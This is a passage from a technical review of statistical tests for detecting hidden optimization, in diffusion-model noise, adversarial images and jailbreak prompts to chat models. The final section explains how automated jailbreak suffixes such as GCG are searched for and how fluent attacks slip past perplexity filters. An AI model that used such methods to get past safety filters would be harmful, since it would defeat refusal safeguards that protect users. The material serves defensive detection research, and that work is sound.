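With photographs, one has to judge by eye or with another network whether the generator could plausibly have produced an optimized result. Seo and colleagues built a case where they could calculate the answer. They simulated a car that, one time in five, turns opposite to its steering command, and trained a video model on 4,000 random drives. For 5,000 new starting points and command sequences, they calculated whether the car could enter a forbidden circle. They then optimized the noise, 1,024 numbers per frame, to make the model predict that the car would enter it.

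With penalties on the radius, isotropy and spectrum of the noise, the optimized videos showed the car entering the circle in most cases where it could, and seldom where it couldn't. Without the penalties, the model often predicted impossible entries. Drawing ten random videos and keeping the worst one rarely produced impossible entries but missed many possible ones. This is good evidence that atypical noise can cause false predictions, because whether the car could enter the circle doesn't depend on how anyone judges the video.

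Larger models gave similar results. The driving model's noise has 921,600 numbers, and the robot-arm model's has 57,600. On the driving model, removing the penalties lowered both the video quality and the match to the requested event. A version of it trained without collisions couldn't produce convincing ones, even with optimization. On the robot-arm model, searching with the penalties raised the share of real task failures it predicted from 54 to 94 percent.

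The same results are discouraging for detecting the search itself. Seo and colleagues used gradients to find rare events while holding all three statistics near their usual values, so what they produced resembles a lucky random draw. If these penalties work as intended, their statistics detect damage to the output better than they detect optimization.

### Over-optimization with a normal radius

Many noise optimizers control only the noise vector's radius, which is its distance from the origin. *ORIGEN* (Min, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this isn't enough. Adding a radius penalty K to a reward R still gives gradient ascent, now on η₁R + η₂K, where η₁ and η₂ are weights, so the search still climbs to a local maximum. K depends only on the radius, so it doesn't restrict movement between points at the same radius.

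In the long run, many different starting points end at the same peaks. If the number of peaks is finite, the optimized latents form a finite set, and their divergence from Gaussian noise is infinite. Each latent can still have a normal radius, in which case a radius test would not detect the optimization. A tester with many samples might notice near-duplicates.

Min and colleagues compared their method with ReNO, an optimizer with a radius penalty, on 1,000 requests for an object facing a given direction. ReNO got the direction right to within 22.5 degrees in 80 percent of cases, and its images matched their prompts less well than those from Min and colleagues' method, with a score of 0.66 against 0.74. ReNO did worse partly because it gets stuck at poor local maxima, so the comparison doesn't measure over-optimization alone.

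Their alternative adds fresh noise at every step:

z ← √(1 − γ) z + γη ∇R + √γ ε,

where ε is a new Gaussian vector, γ sets the step size and η the strength of the reward. Without the reward term, this step turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise exactly, because the variances 1 − γ and γ add up to 1. With the reward, and with small enough steps, the latents settle into a distribution whose density is proportional to the Gaussian density times exp(R/α), where α = 1/(2η). This method got the direction right in 87 percent of cases.

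It is also likely to be harder to detect. The reward in these experiments has a maximum of zero. If one in ten ordinary latents already comes very close to this maximum, the target distribution diverges from the ordinary one by at most about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and no test with a 1 percent false positive rate can have more than about 64 percent power. The program takes only 50 fairly large steps and keeps the best latent it finds, so its output may be easier to detect than this calculation suggests. Still, the optimizer designed to disturb the distribution less also scored higher, which shows that reward and typicality don't always conflict.

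### Changes in the spectrum

*It's Never Too Late* describes a case where a specific statistic other than the radius changes. The paper addresses generators that return nearly the same picture each time a prompt is repeated. Its method optimizes four latents together so that their images differ, with a penalty on the radius. For the generator SDXL-Turbo, a diversity score with a maximum of 4 for four images rose from 2.00 to 4.00, and a quality score rose slightly.

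The optimized noise kept a normal radius but was no longer white. Most of the change fell in the lowest third of the frequencies, which seem to matter most for an image's overall layout. A test on shuffled blocks would miss such a change too, but a test on the spectrum could detect it if the change is large enough.

But a coloured spectrum doesn't prove that anyone optimized a latent. *It's Never Too Late* also tested unoptimized pink noise, whose power falls with frequency f as 1/f^0.2. This alone raised the diversity score from 2.00 to 2.14 and left the quality score almost unchanged. By a rough calculation, such noise diverges from white noise by about 40 nats for a latent of 16,384 numbers, so a good spectral test would flag it nearly every time, even though nobody searched for any of those latents. Someone chose the noise's colour, but that choice was the same for every image.

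### Does typical noise guarantee ordinary images?

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalties on the noise can't prevent reward hacking, mainly because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image. It also shows Tang's method failing despite its penalty. When the method optimized for aesthetics on a prompt asking for a fly, it produced an attractive picture without a fly. When it optimized for darkness, it turned a white cat into an almost entirely black image.

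The failures are real, but the argument about tiny changes doesn't explain them. That argument concerns the distance between two latents, and an optimized latent can be far from its starting point and still be typical. For example, two random latents of 16,384 numbers are usually about 181 units apart, and both are typical.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect evidence of optimization in the noise. Because an image is a function of its noise and prompt, the data-processing inequality implies that, for a given prompt, optimized images can't diverge more from ordinary images than the optimized noise diverges from Gaussian noise. If the images have drifted far, the noise has drifted at least as far, and the chosen statistics failed to detect it. Testing the image may still be easier in practice, since a person can spot a missing fly at once but might never find the corresponding pattern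 in 820,000 numbers.

Zhai and colleagues instead penalize a quantity calculated along the path from noise to image. At each step, they square the length of the network's estimate of the slope of the log-density. They sum these values for the optimized noise and for the original noise, and use the difference between the totals as a stand-in for the divergence between the two image distributions. During optimization on 45 animal prompts, this difference stayed near zero with their method and grew steadily with Tang's.

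That comparison favours their method because only their method penalizes the quantity being measured. Better evidence comes from an independent check, which compared the optimized images with 900 ordinary ones using CMMD, a distance between sets of images based on a separate network's features. The distance was 0.063 for their method and 0.281 for Tang's. In a study, 100 participants preferred their method's images in 80 percent of comparisons. With a larger generator and a different reward, that figure fell to 56 percent.

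Even CMMD measures something broader than reward hacking, because a set of unusually beautiful images differs from an ordinary set even if the generator could easily have produced each image.

### When the optimizer penalizes the test statistic

When an optimizer's objective includes a penalty on a statistic, a normal value of that statistic mostly shows that the penalty worked. The latent's radius is an extreme case because anyone can set it to √D after the search by multiplying the latent by √D/‖z‖, which leaves its direction unchanged. A tester therefore needs a statistic that the optimizer didn't control.

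Combining several statistics helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a penalty on both the moments and the spectrum. It reduced reward hacking more than earlier penalties did, but a low penalty did not reliably mean that a latent was close to Gaussian noise. The paper leaves finding a good direct measure to future work.

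A strong penalty can be detectable because it makes latents vary less than random noise does. The radius penalty of Seo and colleagues is smallest when the radius is exactly √D, and the moment penalty of *InpaintSLat* is smallest when the kurtosis is exactly 3. Random latents vary around these values. The chance that 20 random latents of 16,384 numbers would all have a radius within 0.1 of 128 is about 10⁻¹⁹. A tester with a batch of latents should therefore check whether their statistics vary too little, as well as whether they are too far from normal. Someone who expects this check can optimize each latent toward a different, randomly drawn radius.

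### Recovering the noise from an image

All of this assumes that the tester can see the noise. Someone who has only the finished image must recover the noise from it, and the recovery can create or destroy evidence of optimization.

The starting latent is easiest to recover when a diffusion model's sampler adds no noise along the way. In principle, running the sampler's steps backwards returns that latent. Tang and colleagues mention work by Wallace and colleagues that recovers latents this way to optimize existing images. If the reversal were exact, the latent would contain all the evidence in the image. In practice, each backward step relies on an approximation, and the result can also depend on having the right model, prompt and settings. An image made from unoptimized noise might therefore yield atypical noise because the tester guessed the prompt wrongly.

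A tester can't fully recover the noise from an image if the sampler added noise at every step. About 820,000 random numbers go into an image that Stable Diffusion represents internally with 16,384 numbers, so many different noise vectors lead to practically the same image. The tester can still run a noise-free sampler backwards to get a latent, but it isn't the one that the optimizer changed. Any pattern in the added noise that had no effect on the image is lost.

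Older generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) turn a latent into an image in a single pass and usually come without an inverse. The tester therefore has to search for a latent that reproduces the image. This search is itself an optimization, so the tester could end up detecting the search instead of any optimization behind the image. The drift in *InpaintSLat* had a similar cause. It came from fitting a latent to the known part of a 3D object that nobody had optimized.

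A variational autoencoder's encoder returns a range of possible latents for each image, described by a mean and a spread. The means alone lie inside the Gaussian shell. If the latents as a whole have variance 1 and the spread accounts for 30 percent of it, the means have variance 0.7. With 16,384 coordinates, their typical radius is 107 instead of 128, and a standard radius test would flag almost every ordinary image.

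In each case, the tester can correct for this by passing ordinary images from the same generator through the same recovery procedure and using their statistics as the reference. This removes constant errors, such as the smaller radius of the encoder's means, but not errors that vary between images, such as those that made the latent noise test of Bomatter and colleagues flag photographs with large plain areas. The tester must also once again estimate the reference distribution from examples, as in the benchmarks.

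## Attack experiments: adversarial images

An attacker makes an adversarial image to fool a classifier and may also want it to escape detection, whereas the optimizers in the generator experiments had no tester to evade. The tester sees only the altered image, not the original or the label the attacker wanted. Researchers create the attacked images themselves, so they know which ones a detector should flag.

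How to interpret a detector's score depends on what the attacker knew. Many published detectors did well against unaware attackers, who optimize only against the classifier, but failed against adaptive attackers, who know the detector and take it into account.

### Comparing batches with a kernel

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The tester needs a set of clean images for comparison but no model of what images look like.

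Their statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take any function of an image, average it over each set, and compare the two averages. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class can produce. If a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two images are, defines that class, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent clean images, and y and y′ are independent images from the suspicious source. The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the last measures similarity between the sets. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/b²), where the bandwidth b sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

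To set a threshold, the tester can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split. If both sets are clean and their images are independent, the observed value will exceed 95 percent of the values from the random splits at most about 5 percent of the time. The tester can therefore control the false positive rate without knowing the distribution of images.

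Grosse and colleagues tested handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions of the test flagged it. The table shows the smallest batch size that met this standard.

| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign: one step that changes every feature | 50 | 50 | 50 |
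| Saliency map: changes a few chosen features | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | missed at 500 | 50 | 50 |

These numbers are impressive for a test that uses no information about the classifier, but some of the attacks were crude. The fast gradient sign attack on digits changed each pixel by up to 27.5 percent of its range, almost nine times the 8/255 limit common for CIFAR-10. The attack the test missed changed only about one pixel per image.

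The MMD also responds to harmless changes. Clean digits had an MMD of 0.105 from the training images, and a weaker version of the gradient attack raised this to 0.281. Mirroring the digits, which involves no optimization, raised it to 0.306.

Grosse and colleagues also mixed clean images into the attacked batches. The test flagged fewer batches as the clean share rose, especially when batches were small. Detection falls because the MMD is proportional to α, the fraction of the batch that comes from the attacker, so MMD² is proportional to α². With one attacked image in ten, MMD² is a hundredth of its value for a fully attacked batch.

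They argued that adversarial images can't, in theory, mislead a statistical test, because the images must follow a different distribution from the training data or the classifier would label them correctly. This is reasonable for a batch containing only errors, which ordinary data would almost never produce. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how well the test works on a batch of 50 images.

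Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* showed how large that gap can be. They used a stronger attack that finds smaller changes, and they did not design it to evade the test. The MMD test missed the attack in batches of 100 digits, and on CIFAR-10 it missed it even with all 10,000 test images. Their changes to digits had an average Euclidean length of about 2, whereas the gradient attack that Grosse and colleagues detected could make changes of up to 7.7.

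### Why the first kernel missed the attack

The toy model from the theory section helps explain both results. Suppose images are standard Gaussian vectors with 3,072 coordinates, the attacker moves each image by 7 units, and b² equals the typical squared distance between two images. If the attacker moves every image in the same direction, the MMD test needs about a dozen images per set to reach 95 percent power at a 5 percent false positive rate. If each image moves in its own random direction, the test needs about 2,600 per set.

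In the second case the average image stays the same, and only the spread of the images grows. The kernel responds very weakly to this growth, and sampling noise from all 3,072 directions hides it. A two-sided test on the batch's average squared radius would need only about 34 images, since each perturbation adds 49 to an image's squared radius, which has a standard deviation of 78. The MMD can in principle detect any difference between distributions, but a simple typicality statistic does far better when it measures the property that changed.

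Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the standard MMD test failed. They gave three reasons for the failure. First, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives no extra weight to the places where attacked images differ from clean ones. Second, earlier researchers hadn't tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Third, shuffling assumes that the images are independent, but an attacker can make several adversarial images from one photograph, and this dependence pushes the false positive rate above its nominal value.

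Their kernel multiplies a measure of pixel similarity by a term based on the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The tester uses part of the suspicious data to choose the kernel parameters that maximize the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, then runs the test on the rest. The threshold is set with the wild bootstrap, which accounts for dependence between images by replacing shuffling with random weights that are correlated from one image to the next.

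With sets of 500 images, this test had more power against six attacks than the other valid tests in the comparison. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. So the MMD does respond to adversarial images if the kernel compares suitable features.

This doesn't fully answer the 2017 result, because Gao and colleagues tested larger changes to the images. They set the limit on changes to each colour value at 6/255 or higher. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with a length of about 1.7, while the changes that the older test missed on CIFAR-10 had an average length of about 0.2.

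The better kernel also depends on a guess about the attacker's objective. Features from an image classifier are sensitive to whatever makes classifiers change their answers, which is what these attackers optimize. With the same features, the test might miss images optimized for another purpose, such as carrying a hidden message.

### USAD: testing spread and stability

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the feature-based MMD test loses power quickly as batches get smaller. In one experiment, its power was 91 percent with 100 images, 78 percent with 50 and 59 percent with 20. The paper attributes this to the same weakness as in the toy model, which is that the MMD mainly detects shifts in the features' average, while attacks often change their spread.

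Their first statistic, variance discrepancy, measures the spread directly. For images x and x′ from one source, with features f(x) and f(x′), define

V = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))].

With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between two images. V is small when the features cluster and large when they scatter. The statistic is the squared difference between V for the clean set and V for the batch, so, like a two-sided radius test, it flags batches that are too tightly clustered or too scattered.

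The second statistic measures how stable the features are. Attacked images often end up near the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the classifier's features a lot. The tester makes 200 copies of each image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each copy, and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. An MMD test then compares the matrices from the batch with those from clean images.

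USAD combines the two numbers, written as a vector T, into TᵀS⁻¹T, where S is their covariance matrix on clean batches. This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance from zero. A threshold set by shuffling limits the false positive rate to 5 percent, as long as clean batches come from the reference distribution.

The table shows the power of each test on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes several small gradient steps. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, and every image in the batch was adversarial.

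| Images in the batch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based MMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| Stability alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| Spread alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 images and a limit of 4/255, USAD detected more than 96 percent of batches from each of five attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. At a limit of 1/255, it detected 22 to 81 percent of batches on CIFAR-10 and 14 to 75 percent on ImageNet with the same type of network. When the classifier was a vision transformer instead, it detected every batch at that limit, so the result depends heavily on which network's features the tester uses.

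Mixing in clean images also weakens USAD, though less than it weakens the MMD. The next table gives results for batches of 50 under the same attack as before.

| Attacked share of the batch | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based MMD | 83% | 34% | 20% | 5% |
| Spread alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

At 20 percent, the combined test is less than half as powerful as the spread statistic alone. The stability statistic has almost no power there (7 percent) and mostly adds noise. A tester who doesn't know the objective will be tempted to combine many statistics, and each uninformative one can weaken the test in the same way.

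Enlarging the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raised USAD's power from 65 to 96 percent when the limit was 8/255 and 10 percent of the images were attacked. When only 2 percent were attacked, its power was still just 11 percent with 1,000 images. Part of the problem was that the clean set contained only 100 images. With n clean images and m suspicious ones, sensitivity depends on nm/(n + m), which is always less than n, so a tester with a larger clean set could do better.

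Zhou and colleagues also measured false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The stability test flagged 8 percent of these batches and the spread test 10 percent, against a nominal 5 percent. When the thresholds were raised until only 1 percent of the new batches were flagged, detection stayed above 99 percent for attacks with a limit of 4/255. That is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles the reference data, and a tester can raise the thresholds this way only with a sample of the harmlessly changed data.

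### Detecting single images

A batch test can't identify which image the attacker changed. Most well-known statistics for single images date from 2017 and 2018. They are now mainly of historical interest, although newer detectors reuse the ideas behind them.

*PixelDefend* (2017) used the likelihood of an image under PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10. It ranks the image's likelihood among those of N training images. If T of them are no more likely than the image, its p-value is

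p = (T + 1)/(N + 1).

For new ordinary images, p should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it nearly was. For adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the distribution of p was clearly uneven, even for two attacks designed to make very small changes. PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. This is some of the best early evidence that optimization can leave traces that a tester can find without knowing the objective.

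Adversarial images don't have to lie in regions of low probability, as the theory section shows, although according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), PixelDefend was based on the idea that they do. Many attacks may instead be detectable because they add something like faint noise, which lowers the likelihood of almost any photograph. This explanation fits Bomatter and colleagues' corruption tests, in which a likelihood-based test detected added noise but not warping. Because of the likelihood paradox, the test would also need an upper limit on likelihood.

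Other detectors measured density in the classifier's features. Feinman and colleagues (2017) scored an image by its average similarity to training images of the predicted class, using a Gaussian kernel on the last hidden layer, and flagged low scores. This worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found that 80 percent of adversarial images scored higher than the photographs they came from. An attack that pushes an image firmly into the wrong class can place it among that class's typical members. A two-sided test might catch some of these images, but only those that score higher than most ordinary photographs.

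Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance. At each layer they computed the average feature vector μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class:

M²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

A classifier trained on clean and attacked images then weighted the scores from different layers, so the method relied on examples of attacks as well as a reference distribution.

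Ma and colleagues (2018) instead estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of dimensions that the data seem to fill around an image. If rᵢ is the distance from the image's features to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

If the neighbours fill d dimensions evenly, the number within distance r grows as r to the power d, and the estimated dimension is close to d. Clean images tend to have close neighbours in only a few directions. The idea was that an attack moves an image away from this low-dimensional structure, to a place where the estimated dimension is higher.

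When Gao and colleagues used Mahalanobis and dimensionality features in MMD tests on CIFAR-10, both tests flagged clean batches far more often than the intended 5 percent. They attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation, but that explanation seems incomplete because neither set in this comparison contained perturbed images. The result shows that a feature that reacts strongly to attacks can still produce a test with too many false positives. It doesn't measure the false positive rates of the original detectors, because it comes from batch tests built from their features.

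Shuhai Zhang, Feng Liu and others (2023) later used a diffusion model to build another statistic. They added noise to an image at many levels, estimated the slope of the log-density at each level with the model, and averaged the results into an "expected perturbation score". They then tested single images by using a kernel to compare their scores with those of clean images. This avoids training the detector on a particular classifier, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

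### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers, including the MMD test and Feinman's density score. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker used a strong attack without knowing about the detector. One of these six examined the principal components of hidden-layer activations. Its first stage had detected 80 percent of the adversarial images from an older attack with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack on images of digits, it detected 62 percent with a false positive rate of 37 percent.

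Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably but only on simple data. Grosse and colleagues had also proposed training the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, which caught 98.5 percent of attacks on digits that were not designed to evade it. An adaptive attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only about 10 percent larger.

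The most robust of the ten detectors, also from Feinman and colleagues, ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flagged images on which its answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95 percent of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, a result that alone would have made it look fairly robust. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98 percent of the time.

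Recent results follow the same pattern. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) examines three detectors of AI-generated images, a different task that relies on similar statistics. These detectors reconstruct an image with a diffusion model and look for differences in how well it reconstructs real and generated images. The researchers trained each detector on images from each of four generators, which gave twelve versions. All were reliable on unaltered images, but adaptive changes of up to 8/255 reduced their accuracy to nearly zero, far below the 50 percent expected from chance.

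USAD's results depend heavily on the choice of adaptive attack. In the main experiment, the attacker took five optimization steps to try to fool the classifier while keeping the test statistic low. This reduced USAD's power from 100 to 82 percent on batches of 10 images, but USAD still caught every batch of 30 or more. When Zhou and colleagues ran a different adaptive attack for 200 steps, USAD caught only 45 percent of batches of 50. The extra steps may not account for the whole drop, because the second attack also made much smaller changes to the images, with an average length of 0.07, while the first allowed changes of up to 0.87.

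A recent single-image detector caught none of the images from its own version of the 200-step attack, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that USAD is substantially more robust. This comparison overstates the difference, because USAD bases each decision on a batch of 50 attacked images. A single-image detector that caught only 1.2 percent of attacked images would also raise at least one alarm in about 45 percent of such batches. To match USAD's false positive rate on clean batches, the single-image detector would have to flag no more than about one clean image in a thousand.

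### Does detection at least raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders often reply that a detector can be useful without being unbeatable, because evading it forces the attacker to make larger changes or do more work. Grosse and colleagues made this argument using Android malware. The extra class they added to the classifier didn't reliably detect the attacks, but it raised the average number of features that the attacker had to change from 2.3 to 5.8. They acknowledge that stronger attacks evade their approach, but note that these attacks need more computation.

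Carlini and Wagner measured this cost for several detectors as the average length of the change.

| Detector | Data | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density in feature space | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomized network | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Randomized network | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

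The attacker has to make larger changes, but whether that protects anyone depends on what limits the attacker. People start to notice that something is wrong with a digit when the change reaches a length of 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the randomized network made the attacker's changes five times longer, but they were still invisible. For malware, having to change more features could matter a great deal, because the program must still work. Grosse and colleagues didn't impose that requirement, so their figures don't measure how much it would have hindered an attacker.

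The feature-based MMD test also made attacks less successful. When attackers tried to evade the test as well as fool the classifier, only 61 percent of their images fooled it, compared with 100 percent before, and the test still detected the batches. This drop is better evidence for the defenders than a longer but invisible change to the images. Still, an attacker with a copy of the classifier could discard the failures and would need only about 1.6 attempts per success. The attack could also have been stronger if the attacker had tried to anticipate how the tester retunes the kernel on each suspicious batch. Gao and colleagues instead had the attacker target a version with fixed settings, on the grounds that nobody could know the final kernel in advance.

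The argument that evading a detector takes extra effort applies more strongly to hidden optimization in general when the optimizer has no access to the detector. A search that nobody directed against a test resembles an attacker unaware of it, so the high detection rates against unaware attackers are more relevant. Developers can unintentionally change this by selecting for samples that pass the test, which happens if they discard every flagged sample and keep optimizing on the rest, or adjust their system until the alarms stop.

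### What a convincing evaluation contains

Testing a detector first requires a strong attack. Many early detectors had been tested only against the fast gradient sign method, whose inventors wanted to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to produce the images that are hardest to detect. Carlini and Wagner recommend using strong iterative attacks, then adaptive ones designed for the detector being tested. They also recommend publishing the code, since they had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied.

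A failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been badly designed. Evaluators should show that their attack works when they switch the detector off, and that using more optimization steps or allowing larger changes to the image doesn't alter the conclusion. If Tramèr's reduction shows that the claimed robustness would imply a far better classifier than any known one, a flaw in the evaluation is the more likely explanation.

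The results should include power at a stated false positive rate, preferably 1 percent, because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a detector flags clean images. A detector with 60 percent accuracy is valuable if it never flags clean images but worthless if it flags most of them. Results for batches should also include the batch size, the size of the clean set and the share of attacked images. In batches of 1,000 images, for example, USAD's power against one attack rose from 7 percent when 1 percent of the images were attacked to 96 percent when 10 percent were.

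Evaluators need more than one dataset. Detectors that looked good on digits often failed on CIFAR-10, where much smaller changes are enough to fool a classifier. Evaluators should also test harmless alterations, such as mirroring and compression, and newly collected photographs, to find out whether a detector responds to optimization or to any change at all. Random noise of the same size as the attack is a particularly useful control. If a detector flags the noise as often as the attack, it is measuring the size of the change, and the results don't show that it can recognize optimization.

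## Attack experiments: adversarial prompts to language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but in 2023 researchers began to find them by automated search. The usual method appends a suffix to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to comply.

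Unlike an altered image in an attack on an image classifier, an altered prompt in an attack on a language model doesn't have to look like the original. However, text consists of discrete tokens, so the attacker can't take the small steps that let image attacks succeed with little computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that a prompt attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack.

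### Perplexity and typicality

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt x₁, …, xₙ is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a fair draw from 20 options.

The logarithm of the perplexity is the information per token, the same quantity that defines the typical set. In text, the expected information changes with position. After "once upon a", nearly all the probability falls on one token, while after "my sister's name is" it spreads over many. The expected information at each position is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. A long text is therefore typical for the model if its average information per token is close to the average of these entropies.

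Perplexity filters simplify this test. They compare a prompt's perplexity with a fixed threshold instead of with the entropy, and flag only high values. A single word repeated a thousand times has very low perplexity, so it passes, although hardly any user would write it. Users' prompts aren't samples from the model, so the tester has to set the threshold using real prompts.

### Why searched prompts read as gibberish

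Jain and colleagues tested their filters on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that optimizes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps. GCG uses gradients to propose replacement tokens and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely, whether or not the resulting text is readable.

A rough count shows why the result is almost never readable. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and about 30 of them read naturally at any position. Then only about one in 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 tokens is fluent. A search that doesn't select for fluency will almost always end at a string that isn't fluent, usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

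A long prompt can hide such a suffix from a filter that averages over all its tokens. If 180 ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and 20 suffix tokens have 8, the average is 3.5 nats. The suffix raises the perplexity only from 20 to 33, which may be well within the usual range. A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each short stretch of the prompt and flags the prompt if any stretch scores too high. Ten tokens from inside this suffix have a perplexity of about 3,000, and the position of the window shows roughly where the suffix is. But perplexity also varies more across short stretches of harmless text than across long ones, so a rare name or a line of code can set off the filter.

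### The first perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that nobody had optimized. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the collection. They then tested requests with GCG suffixes, using five chat models to compute the perplexities. The windowed filter caught all of these requests, while the plain filter missed 1 percent with one model and none with the others.

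The filters also flagged some harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, that passed.

| Model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.94 | 85.22 |
| Falcon | 97.27 | 96.15 |
| Guanaco | 94.29 | 83.85 |
| ChatGLM | 95.65 | 97.52 |
| MPT | 92.42 | 92.92 |
| Average | 93.71 | 91.13 |

The average false positive rate was therefore about 6 percent for the plain filter and 9 percent for the windowed one, which Jain and colleagues considered too high for a filter that simply rejects prompts. The rates differ widely between models, perhaps because a single extreme AdvBench request determines each threshold.

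Jain and colleagues also let the attacker penalize perplexity during the search. With a small penalty, nearly all attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. With a larger penalty, the attacks worked no better than the requests without a suffix. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attacker. Of these shorter attacks, 52 percent succeeded against the model and 32 percent passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak to find text that was both fluent and effective.

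### Fluent attacks

Newer attacks find adversarial text that is also readable. AutoDAN writes the suffix from left to right and scores each candidate token for readability and for its effect on the target model. AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write suffixes. More generally, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that fluent manipulative prompts pass perplexity filters.

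These attacks can pass a perplexity test even when the optimization is strong. Suppose an attacker draws ten candidate tokens from the model at each of 30 positions and keeps the one that best serves the objective. The text can then diverge from ordinary samples by up to about 42 nats, ten times what reliable detection requires. But if the objective is unrelated to the candidates' probabilities, the average perplexity doesn't change.

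Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, suggest that an attacker who must stay fluent benefits from positions where many continuations are plausible, because these offer more tokens to choose from. If so, even fluent attacks should leave a trace, because next-token entropy would rise when the suffix begins and stay high.

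Their detector uses the developer's fixed instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, as its reference. It computes the median entropy of those tokens and a robust estimate of their standard deviation. For each token of the user's message, it then computes Zₜ, the number of these standard deviations by which the entropy exceeds the median, and updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

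The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In ordinary text, high and low entropies are supposed to cancel, so W keeps returning to zero. A lasting increase in entropy accumulates in W even if no single token or window is extreme.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the entropy detector on 1,012 prompts from five kinds of attack, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexities of three of the fluent attacks. Across six models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, as the matching was meant to ensure. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91, and the entropy detector reached 0.82 to 0.91. The windowed filter did better than the entropy detector on one model, Vicuna-7B.

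Accumulating over tokens seems to matter more than using entropy. With LLaMA-2-7B, the running total had an AUROC of 0.88 when it used entropy and 0.92 when it used the information of the actual tokens. The corresponding single-token tests had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.78.

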